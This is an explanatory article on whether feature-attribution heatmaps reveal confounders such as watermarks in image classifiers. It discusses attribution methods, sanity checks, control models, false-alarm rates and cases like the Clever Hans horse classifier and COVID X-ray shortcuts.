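# Whether feature attributions detect confounders in image models or highlight them by coincidence

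## Confounders, attribution maps and the question

Feature attribution methods score each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to a machine learning model's output, and researchers usually draw the scores over the image as a heatmap. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied one such method to a classifier that recognised horses well, and the heatmap fell mostly on a photographer's watermark in the corner of the picture. The case became a standard example of attribution exposing a model that had learned the wrong thing. But a watermark is also bright, sharp-edged and unlike its surroundings, so any model's heatmap might have highlighted it, regardless of what the model had learned.

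Clever Hans was a horse, famous around 1900, who seemed to do arithmetic but was watching the faces of the people questioning him. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) equates Clever Hans behaviour in a model with reliance on a shortcut, an unintended cue in the training data that happens to go with the right answer. Such a model does well on test images from the same source as its training data. If it identifies horses by a watermark, though, it will probably do badly on horse photos without one.

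How does a watermark come to go with horses at all? The images came from an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) the horse pictures were especially likely to carry a copyright mark. The photographer explains both things:

$$\text{watermark} \leftarrow \text{photographer} \rightarrow \text{label}$$

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) defines confounding as a situation in which an unobserved variable influences both an input feature and the label, so that the two become statistically associated although neither causes the other. In strict causal terms, the confounder would be the photographer, but in work on image models the word usually means the watermark, an image feature associated with the label only because a third factor influences both.

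An artifact is a visible thing in an image, such as a watermark, a hospital tag or a stripe, whether or not it correlates with a label. If an experimenter stamps a watermark on 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures, the watermark is a confounder because it correlates with the label, but if they stamp it on half of each, it is only an artifact. A model trained on the first set is a confounded model, one trained on the second is a balanced model, and one that never saw the watermark in training is a clean model.

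A feature is informative if it is statistically associated with the label, and only some informative features are confounders. A genetic mutation that causes a disease is informative about the disease, and so is an anatomical change caused by the disease. Clark and colleagues point out that a model can exploit all of these associations equally well and cannot tell them apart. Confounding is not always harmful. If a genetic disposition produces both a patient's symptoms and a visible change in a brain scan, the link between scan and diagnosis may still hold in new hospitals. The watermark is a problem because its link to the label breaks when somebody else takes the pictures.

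Reliance means that the model uses the artifact as evidence for a class. Adding the artifact, removing it, or breaking its association with the label then changes the predictions accordingly, so reliance can be measured without a heatmap.

Salience, by contrast, is a property of the image and has nothing to do with any model. It is how much a structure stands out by brightness, contrast or edges. An ordinary edge filter gives a rough measure of it, and a map of that sort, computed from the image alone, can serve as a model-free baseline to set beside a heatmap. (The literature muddies this by calling some heatmaps "saliency maps". Those are attribution maps, and whether they follow salience is part of what is in dispute.)

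### How the methods compute a map

Most of the models here are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of learned filters. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, a rectifier (ReLU) replaces a negative sum with zero, and the last layer produces one score per class. $f(x)$ is the score of the class of interest on image $x$, and $x_i$ is one pixel value.

The input gradient is the simplest method. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the size of the derivative of the class score at each pixel, using the largest value across the colour channels:

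$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A high gradient marks a pixel where a very small change would shift the score a lot. Because the gradient measures only this local effect, it can miss a pixel that contributed to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-pixel network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 2 takes the output from 0 to 1, but the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there is zero and the only pixel gets no credit.

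Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, normally all black, to the real image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Each pixel's score is its share of the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on the baseline. The scores add up exactly to that difference, a property called completeness. In the one-pixel example, the pixel now gets the full score of 1. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line are enough.

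With a black baseline, the factor in front of the integral is the pixel's own value, so a black pixel scores zero however much the model depends on its being black, while a bright pixel has its gradients multiplied by a large number. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a black baseline may give cleaner pictures of edges than a baseline of random noise. So the formula itself could favor bright structures, independently of training.

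They also argued that reasonable axioms single out their method. Others found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports these and supplies replacements for the claims. Completeness, linearity and the other axioms concern how to divide up a function's output, regardless of where the function came from.

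Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) is the method behind the horse heatmap. It starts with the output score and hands it back down the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. If neuron $i$ has activation $x_i$ and feeds neuron $j$ through weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, and neuron $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ down roughly in proportion to these contributions. The epsilon rule is

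$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_i z_{ij} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_i z_{ij}\right)}\,R_j$$

where the small $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. If $P_j$ is the sum of the positive contributions to neuron $j$ and $N_j$ the sum of the negative ones, then

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \begin{cases} \alpha\, R_j\, z_{ij} / P_j & \text{if } z_{ij} > 0 \\ \beta\, R_j\, z_{ij} / N_j & \text{if } z_{ij} < 0 \end{cases}$$

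Under either rule, a pixel scores highly if it contributed to neurons that contributed to the class score, but the two rules can give quite different numbers. For a neuron with relevance 2 and two inputs contributing 3 and −1, the epsilon rule gives the inputs 3 and −1 (ignoring the tiny $\epsilon$). The alpha-beta rule gives them 4 and −2 with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$, a common setting, and 2 and 0 with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. The total is 2 in each case. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that LRP can produce different maps for two networks whose outputs agree on every input.

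Deconvolution also runs backwards through the network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, repeat the same three steps at every layer. They first undo the pooling (the step that keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood) by putting each value back where the maximum had been. They then set negative values to zero and apply the layer's filters flipped. The result shows the image structures that activated the chosen neuron. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced a variant, Guided Backpropagation, in *Striving for Simplicity*. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as a combination of Deconvolution and the gradient. Its map shows the pixels that activated the neurons through which a positive signal flows back. The methods differ only in what happens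 at a rectifier, and the table gives the signal that each one passes down.

| Value entering the ReLU on the forward pass | Signal coming back from above | Input gradient | Deconvolution | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge that a reconstruction resembles a small piece of the original image, because the recorded positions of the maxima are specific to that image. This resemblance is useful for seeing what a neuron responds to, but less useful for deciding whether we can infer anything about training from a watermark visible on the map.

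Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps $A^k$ still keep their spatial layout, and weight each map by its average gradient over the $Z$ positions in it:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

Grad-CAM highlights a region if it activates the feature maps that raise the class score. The final ReLU removes regions that lower the score, which Selvaraju and colleagues expect to belong mostly to other objects. The map is only 14 by 14 cells for two widely used networks, so a small watermark may occupy a cell or two. Although coarse, the map depends on the class. On a photograph containing both a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlighted the correct animal for each class, while Guided Backpropagation produced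 nearly the same picture for both.

Perturbation methods change the image, leaving the network's internals untouched, and measure how the output changes. Occlusion covers one region $r$ at a time and scores it by the drop in output, $f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } r})$. Zeiler and Fergus did this by sliding a grey square across photographs. In one photograph of a dog and a ball, covering the dog's face changed the predicted label from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball".

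LIME hides many random combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the results,

$$f(x_s) \approx w_0 + \sum_r w_r s_r$$

where $s_r$ is 1 if region $r$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The weight $w_r$ estimates how much the region adds to the score, in images not too far from the original. SHAP over image regions uses the Shapley value from game theory. It reveals the $n$ regions one by one, notes how much the score changes when region $r$ appears, and averages over the possible orders $\pi$:

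$$\phi_r = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[f(x_{\text{before } r \text{ and } r}) - f(x_{\text{before } r})\right]$$

A region's score is its average contribution over the different orders in which regions can be revealed. Even a 100-by-100 image has 10,000 pixels and far too many orderings to test, so people group pixels into regions and sample the orders. All the perturbation methods share a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues raise about tests of this type. A half-covered photograph may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's score may drop for that reason alone.

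GradientSHAP takes gradients at random points between a baseline and the image, then multiplies their average by the difference between the image and the baseline. Despite its name, it does not hide regions of the image. With a single fixed baseline, it is a sampling estimate of Integrated Gradients. Clark and colleagues tested GradientSHAP with an all-zero baseline, so their results for "SHAP" should not be applied to the region-based version without a separate test. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree even on a simple function. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

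### What "detecting" a confounder can mean

Each of these computations takes a trained model and an image, sometimes with a baseline, but not the training labels. A heatmap can therefore reveal the association between watermarks and horses only through the model, so the phrase "the method detected the confounder" can mean several things.

Saying that an attribution map detects a confounder may mean only that the map shows what influenced the prediction for a given image. This is a claim about the function $f$ at that single image, and in principle one can check it without knowing anything about the training data.

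It may mean that the highlighted feature carries information about the label. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, write this requirement down as the statistical association property. If a method $e$ gives feature $x_j$ importance, then $x_j$ and the label $y$ must be statistically dependent:

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \Rightarrow x_j \not\perp y$$

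"Detect" may also mean that the map lets a person conclude that the model has learned a shortcut. This meaning made the horse example famous, and it is the one that matters to somebody deciding whether to fix or discard a model. The experiments with watermarks, tags and stripes mostly test this claim.

An attribution map can be accurate about one prediction and still mislead about whether the model relies on a shortcut. Suppose a clean model sorts cats from dogs, and someone pastes a watermark onto a photograph of a dog. The watermark hides some fur and adds some edges, and the dog score drops from 4.0 to 3.7. An accurate map should attribute part of that change to the watermark. But the model was trained without watermarks and has not learned to associate them with either animal, and on the next photograph the same mark might raise the score. Anyone who infers a shortcut from the map has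 been misled by a false alarm, a heatmap that highlights the artifact although the model does not rely on it. A balanced model can lead to the same mistake if it uses the watermark as a suppressor, a feature with no label information that helps it subtract noise from the animal underneath. Taking absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues do for gradients and Clark and colleagues do for every method, makes the error easier to make because evidence for "dog" and evidence against it then look alike.

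Knowing that a feature is informative does not establish whether it is a confounder either. The classifier that recognised horses by watermarks on the images also recognised trains by rails and boats by water. Rails are a shortcut if the model will have to recognise trains without them, as in a museum, but perhaps not otherwise. Clark and colleagues note that human experts have to make this judgement, using their own knowledge of where the data came from and where the model will be used.

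The expert also needs to know whether a strange map is caused by the model or by the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they could not think of an empirical test that separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, so they turned to axioms. With a watermark, an experimenter can approach this problem more directly by controlling which models can learn to use it. A heatmap that highlights a watermark is evidence of a shortcut only to the extent that a model that does not rely on the watermark would have produced a different heatmap.

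## How to tell detection from coincidence

Suppose an auditor runs an attribution method on somebody else's image classifier, and the heatmap highlights a watermark. How suspicious should the auditor be? That depends on how often the method highlights watermarks in models that rely on them, and how often it does so in models that don't. Bayes' rule combines these two rates with the probability of confounding before anyone looked at a heatmap:

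$$P(C\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(F\mid C)\,P(C)+P(F\mid \bar C)\,P(\bar C)}$$

Here $C$ means that the model relies on the watermark, $\bar C$ that it does not, and $F$ that the heatmap flags the watermark.

Frequent false alarms make a flagged watermark weak evidence of confounding. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are confounded, and a method flags the watermark in 90% of the confounded models and 85% of the clean ones. That gives 90 correct flags and 765 false alarms, so the probability that a flagged model is confounded is 90/855, or about 10.5%, compared with 10% before the heatmap. If the method still flagged 90% of the confounded models but only 10% of the clean ones, there would be 90 false alarms and the probability would be 50%.

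Examples of confounded models whose heatmaps highlight the confounder, such as the horse heatmap, are evidence only about the 90% hit rate, which is how often the method highlights an artifact the model relies on. This is true however many examples are collected. Estimating the false-alarm rate requires running the same method on models that do not rely on the artifact.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

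Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced comparisons of this kind for heatmaps, although without a confounder. They replaced a trained network's learned weights with random ones and checked whether the heatmap changed. In the cascading version, they started at the output layer and worked down until they had randomised every layer, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large photo classifier. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others.

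"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests attribution methods on networks trained on small images of digits and clothing with shuffled labels. These networks reach more than 95% accuracy on the training set by memorising it, and can only guess on new images. If an attribution method produces the same heatmap for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, the heatmap cannot explain anything about how images relate to labels.

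The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input (the gradient multiplied by the pixel value) gave mixed results. In a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable on the map after several blocks of the network had been randomised, and the absolute scores still ranked the pixels in much the same order. But when the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues explain that multiplying a gradient by the image leaves the image visible in the map, whatever the gradient is. Taking absolute values of these maps discards the signs,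 which had changed with the model.

They also worked out why edges show up, using a network with a single 3-by-3 filter $w$, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. Its gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform part of the image, neighbouring positions share the same pattern of active and inactive units, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, and a line appears on the map. This happens with random weights too, so the outline of a watermark could appear on the map of a network that has learned nothing. Whether deep networks behave the same way is less clear, and Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that they might.

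Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had decided the outcome. A digit is the only object in its picture. A good map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of an untrained network may highlight it as well, because there is nothing else to highlight. The two maps then agree, even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the model. In their causal graph, the task $T$ influences both the model $M$ and the test image $X$, and both of these influence the map $S$:

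$$M \leftarrow T \rightarrow X \rightarrow S, \qquad M \rightarrow S$$

The paper calls this confounding, though the word may not be quite right, since holding the image fixed already blocks the indirect path in the paper's own graph. But its experiments demonstrate that the comparison depends on which task the trained network has learned.

Researchers randomly chose half of a set of digit images, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to recognise which digits were cut. On an intact digit, the trained network's Guided Backpropagation map looked quite different from an untrained network's. They then added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, and each one's map highlighted the object it needed for its task. In a third task, they put two photographs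 together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled the image by the espresso. The trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while an untrained network's map highlighted both objects. The differences are large, but the evidence is example maps judged by eye.

Guided Backpropagation can therefore be sensitive to the model, and the 2018 result is no reason to reject it for every task. On ordinary digits, though, its maps look much the same whether or not the model has been trained, and it makes little difference to an auditor whether the method or the task causes this. Yona and Greenfeld accept the result for digits and agree that a debugging method must depend on the model. They worry that this requirement is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, which seems right for confounders. A method's maps can change greatly when the model's weights are randomized, yet be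 the same whether or not watermarks appeared with dogs in the training images.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that pure noise easily passes the randomisation check. The usual similarity measure for two maps contains their covariance, which is near zero for unrelated noise maps, so they count as very different and pass. They also found that good methods may do badly because randomising the top layers leaves the filters below intact, and the network still ignores whatever those filters ignore. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did badly on the randomisation check but clearly beat the input gradient and Integrated Gradients on a test that blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the class score.

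Researchers still use the check. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies it to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of classifier. It is a reasonable minimum, but a network with random weights differs from a trained one in everything the trained one has learned. To test for confounders, researchers should compare models that all recognise cats and dogs and differ only in what they learned about the watermark.

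### What each control excludes

A heatmap may highlight an artifact for reasons other than reliance, and each reason predicts a different pattern across confounded, balanced and clean models. Clark and colleagues set out the predictions before testing them with watermarks. For test images that contain the artifact, they come to roughly this:

| Why the map highlights the artifact | Confounded model | Balanced model | Clean model |
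|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses it as evidence for a class | High | Low | Low |
| The model uses it as a suppressor | High | High, perhaps slightly less | Low |
| It is new to the model | Low | Low | High |
| It is salient in the image | High | High | High |

The pattern means nothing unless the confounded models really rely on the artifact. A network may see watermarks on 80% of its dogs and still classify by the ears, and then a heatmap that ignores the watermark is correct. So the experimenter needs proof of reliance from the model's behaviour. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, took images that lacked the artifact and that the model did not assign to the associated class $j$. They added the artifact and counted how often the prediction switched to $j$:

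$$\text{spurious score}=P\left[\hat y(x\text{ with artifact})=j \;\middle|\; \hat y(x)\neq j\right]$$

Models above 0.85 counted as reliant. A normal model had to stay below 0.1 for every class and every artifact in the study. The second requirement matters because a normal model may respond to an artifact by accident, and flagging that artifact would then be correct.

The balanced model controls for familiarity with watermarks. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, putting watermarks on 80% of one and 20% of the other marks half of all the pictures, the same share as in the balanced model's training set. Only the link between watermark and label differs. If the confounded models' maps highlight the watermark more, familiarity cannot be the reason.

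A balanced model may still have learned to use the watermark as a suppressor. A clean model cannot have learned this, so if the watermark is highlighted equally strongly in a clean model, the highlighting does not depend on learning about watermarks. But the watermark is new to a clean model, and novelty may itself attract attribution. An experiment with only confounded and clean models could therefore mistake a learned suppressor for a shortcut, or miss a real effect of reliance because novelty had raised the clean models' scores too.

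Comparing attributions for the same image with and without the artifact rules out the region itself as the cause of a high score. For example, a watermark in the middle of a picture may cover a dog's face, which would get a high score anyway. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes, with every object equally common in every type of scene. Removing the objects raised the scene classifier's accuracy from 94.0% to 95.5%, so the objects mattered less to it than the background they covered. Yang and Kim counted a map as a false positive if it gave the region a higher score with the object than without it. Random regions would produce about 50% false positives. Grad-CAM and the plain input gradient had the fewest false positives of the methods tested.

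Comparing paired images can mislead when the artifact always sits in the same place. An empty corner is then evidence for "cat", just as a watermarked corner is evidence for "dog". Clark and colleagues point out that a perfect method might therefore score the corner highly in both versions. If the model is confounded, a small difference in the corner's score between the two images doesn't necessarily mean the method failed.

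A baseline that ignores the model, such as an edge filter, shows how much of the highlighting the image alone can produce. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) compares 16 attribution methods on two networks with a planted weakness, a small patch that triggers a wrong class. The score was the correlation between each map and the patch's true position, over 100 images. Only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge filter. Five other methods, including the input gradient and LIME, did modestly better than the filter on average. So even when a model certainly relies on a patch, a map that covers the patch may show no more than an edge filter would. The experiment included no networks without the weakness, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

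Matching artifacts for salience controls for brightness and contrast more directly. An experimenter could put two marks of equal size and contrast into the training images, with one tied to the label and the other added at random. If the maps highlight both equally, they do not reflect the association. Another option, which Clark and colleagues used in their watermark study, is to keep the picture the same but reverse its encoding, so that dark pixels get high values. They also want future test images in which the informative feature blends into its background, since a method that favours salient structures gets undeserved credit when that feature is also the brightest.

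A pattern across a graded series of networks is less likely to be an accident than a difference between two. Yang and Kim pasted a dog into every picture of one scene type, then of two, and so on up to all ten, and trained a network on each version. When only the bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog from a bamboo forest cut accuracy from 97% to 78%. When every scene type had dogs, removing the dog cut accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog fell closely in line with this shrinking loss of accuracy. Guided Backpropagation's attributions changed very little, and the dog's outline stayed visible throughout.

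Finally, the person judging the heatmap should not know what to look for. Someone who has heard about the watermark will find it among the map's many other highlights, and may overlook how many of those are just as strong. Adebayo and colleagues therefore told only some of their 200 participants about possible artifacts. Automatic scoring has the same problem. Adding up the attribution inside the watermark's known outline can show that a method would confirm a suspicion, but not that it would have raised one.

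### Scoring models instead of images

Testing whether confounding changes heatmaps requires multiple confounded and multiple balanced networks, because even networks trained on identical data differ when they start from different random weights. If an experimenter compares one confounded and one balanced network, using more images gives a more precise estimate of the difference between those two, but it can't show whether the next pair would differ in the same direction. Because the auditor's question is whether a given model is confounded, the relevant sample size is the number of trained models.

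This affects how to read some very small p-values. For their significance tests, Clark and colleagues took one data split and averaged the scores over five networks per training condition. That left 1,440 scores for each condition and each version of the test images, one per image, and p-values below $10^{-16}$. The values support a claim about further images shown to these networks, but they are much weaker evidence about further training runs. (The study had five networks on each of five splits, so an analysis by network would be possible.)

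Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, come closer to the auditor's situation. For each artifact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, all from different starting weights. A second network was then trained to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it, using 70 models of each kind. The score was this network's accuracy on new images with the remaining 30 models of each kind, where guessing would give 0.5.

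They also tested the measure on artificial heatmaps of known quality. Maps of pure noise scored 0.512, as they should. But the noise maps scored 0.965 and perfect maps 1.000 on a scale of visual similarity to the correct map from Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 work, so someone using that scale could easily miss that the noise maps were useless. Even the perfect maps scored only 0.823 on the new measure, because some images contained neither the artifact nor its associated class, and the two kinds of model had identical maps for those images.

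Terms such as "false-positive rate" can have a different meaning in image-level measures. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) put four photographs into a mosaic, two of them from the class in question. They count positive attribution on the other two as false positive, and from this they calculate measures such as a false-positive rate and sensitivity. These are shares of the attribution within a mosaic, so a method with a false-positive rate of 10% in this sense might flag a watermark in far more than 10% of clean models.

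One simple way to score a model is to average the extra attribution on the watermark when it is present, over a fixed set of images. Any threshold on this score gives a hit rate among the confounded models and a false-alarm rate among the balanced or clean ones. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for all thresholds. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen confounded model scores higher than a randomly chosen model that does not rely on the artifact, so 0.5 means coincidence and 1 means perfect separation.

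If three confounded models score 2.3, 2.1 and 1.9 and three balanced ones score 2.2, 1.8 and 1.7 (again invented), the confounded model scores higher in 7 of the 9 possible pairs, for an area of 0.78. A permutation test measures how often randomly shuffled labels would give an area at least this large. There are 20 ways to label three of the six models as confounded, and 4 of them give an area that large, so $p = 0.2$. Even perfect separation would only give $p = 0.05$. With five models of each kind, there are 252 ways, and perfect separation gives a p-value of about 0.004. Shuffling must assign the same label to all of a model's images, and if several models share a data split, it should stay within that split.

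The probability that a flagged model is confounded depends on how common confounding is, which the area under the ROC curve does not reflect. To calculate that probability, the auditor has to fix a threshold beforehand, read the true and false positive rates off the curve, and use Bayes' rule to combine them with an estimate of the share of similar models that are confounded.

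## Confounders found in models trained on real data

The belief that heatmaps detect confounders comes mostly from a few cases in which someone noticed that a heatmap highlighted something odd, then showed by other means that the model relied on it. The best known is a model that relied on a watermark to recognize horses.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 object classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that records local edge patterns, summarises them separately for eight overlapping areas of each picture, and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. The other was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, which they then fine-tuned on PASCAL. The two did about equally well on horses, as measured by average precision, which reflects how well a model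 ranks pictures of horses above the rest. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.5% and the neural network 81.6%.

The network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map, which became famous, highlighted the copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and people had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing. The Fisher vector model summarises each area of the picture separately, so it can easily learn a tag that keeps appearing in the same area.

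Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited some pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow, which the model correctly did not classify as a horse, and when they pasted in the tag, it did. The second edit is the more convincing one. Removing a tag might disturb a prediction in some accidental way, but it is hard to see why adding one should turn a car into a horse unless the model treats the tag as evidence for horses. (The meadow may have helped, since this model also uses surroundings such as riding hurdles.)

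So this model relied on this tag, but the edits don't show whether the map would have left the corner dark if it had not. The neural network's map left the corner dark, but the network is not a proper control because it had a different architecture and different training pictures, and the maps came from different LRP rules. The network's map used the alpha-beta rule, while the Fisher vector model's used the epsilon rule together with one that spreads relevance evenly over each patch of pixels. Any of these differences could explain why the maps differ. A proper control would be a second Fisher vector model trained on the same photographs with the tags removed or spread evenly over the classes. Clark and colleagues made a similar comparison with watermarks and neural networks in 2026.

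### Clustering the maps

Nobody can look through thousands of heatmaps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to sort them. It computes an LRP map for every picture of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size, and groups similar maps by spectral clustering. In a standard version of spectral clustering, $w_{ij}$ is the similarity between maps $i$ and $j$, and one computes the eigenvalues of

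$$L = D - W, \qquad D_{ii}=\sum_j w_{ij}$$

If the maps fall into $k$ groups with no similarity between groups, exactly $k$ eigenvalues are zero. Real groups overlap a little, so there are $k$ small eigenvalues and then a jump, called the eigengap. For example, four maps in two pairs, with similarity 1 within a pair and 0.05 between pairs, give eigenvalues of 0, 0.2, 2.1 and 2.1. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups. A person then needs to look at only a few groups of maps.

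SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector model's maps for horse images. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the tag in the remaining two, one made up of upright photographs and the other of wide ones.

Using SpRAy, Lapuschkin and colleagues also found that the neural network had learned to use the padding around pictures as evidence for "aeroplane". The network only accepts square pictures, so they had filled out the others by repeating the pixels at the border. In photographs of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky. They had missed the network's reliance on padding when they inspected the maps for all 20 classes by eye. When they changed the method of padding, the network's output changed strongly.

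The padding is in some ways better evidence for attribution than the watermark. A strip of plain blue has almost no edges, so a map that merely traced sharp structures would have missed it. Ordinary inspection also failed in this case, since the experts had the right maps and didn't see the problem. SpRAy does not control for salience, though. If LRP highlighted every sharp-edged tag regardless of training, tags in the same corner would still produce a group of similar maps.

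### Wolves in the snow and COVID-19 X-rays

The other famous example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained it to be bad on purpose. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and fitted a logistic regression to features from a pretrained network. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position. They therefore knew from the design and the predictions that it relied on the background, before anyone looked at a heatmap.

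"Why Should I Trust You?" tested whether people could work out that a classifier was using snow to tell wolves from huskies. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same pictures with LIME maps.

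| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These are large changes, but it is unclear how much of them the maps caused. The same students answered the same questions twice about the same ten pictures, and 12 of them had already suspected the snow. A second group that looked again without maps would have shown how much a second look alone changed the answers. More importantly, no students saw maps from a good classifier. Snow often fills half the picture, and if a good classifier's maps had also highlighted some of it, students might have distrusted that model too. It is also not certain which cue the bad model had learned. Ribeiro and colleagues describe it as snow "or light background at the bottom", and a reader cannot tell which it was from a map that highlights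 the ground.

In its text experiment, "Why Should I Trust You?" did compare a better model with a worse one. One classifier was trained on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, and the other on the same posts with many giveaway words removed. The first was more accurate on the original test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on religious websites (57.3% against 69.0%). People who saw LIME explanations of both classifiers side by side mostly chose the one that did better on the websites. So explanations can help people tell which model relies more on giveaways, at least when the giveaways are words and people have both models to compare.

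DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, examined networks that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. One shortcut was the laterality marker, a letter on the image that shows which side is left or right. As well as using heatmaps, they tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals, where performance dropped, and used a generative network to make COVID-negative X-rays resemble positive ones, to see what changed. The drop shows that the networks had learned something that did not carry over to new hospitals, but not what that was. The generated images show what distinguishes the two sets of X-rays, which is slightly different from what a particular classifier uses. Together, these results are strong evidence that the networks used shortcuts, but they do not establish whether the markers would also have been highlighted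 in the heatmap of a network that had no reason to use them.

### How striking examples inflate the hit rate

Suppose heatmaps really highlight the confounder in only 30% of confounded models. A researcher who finds a watermark on the map has a good story and publishes it half the time. One whose maps show nothing unusual usually doesn't know that there is anything to report, and such cases reach print only 2% of the time. If $h$ is the true hit rate, and $p$ and $q$ are the chances that a hit and a miss get published, the hit rate in the literature is

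$$\frac{hp}{hp+(1-h)q}=\frac{0.3\times 0.5}{0.3\times 0.5+0.7\times 0.02}\approx 0.91$$

The numbers are invented, but the direction of the error is not in doubt so long as hits are easier to publish than misses.

False alarms also go unpublished. When a heatmap highlights a watermark, a careful researcher will remove the watermark from the image, and if the prediction stays the same, there is no discovery to report. This check makes the published cases convincing, but it also filters out the cases we would need to estimate how often heatmaps highlight features that don't affect the prediction.

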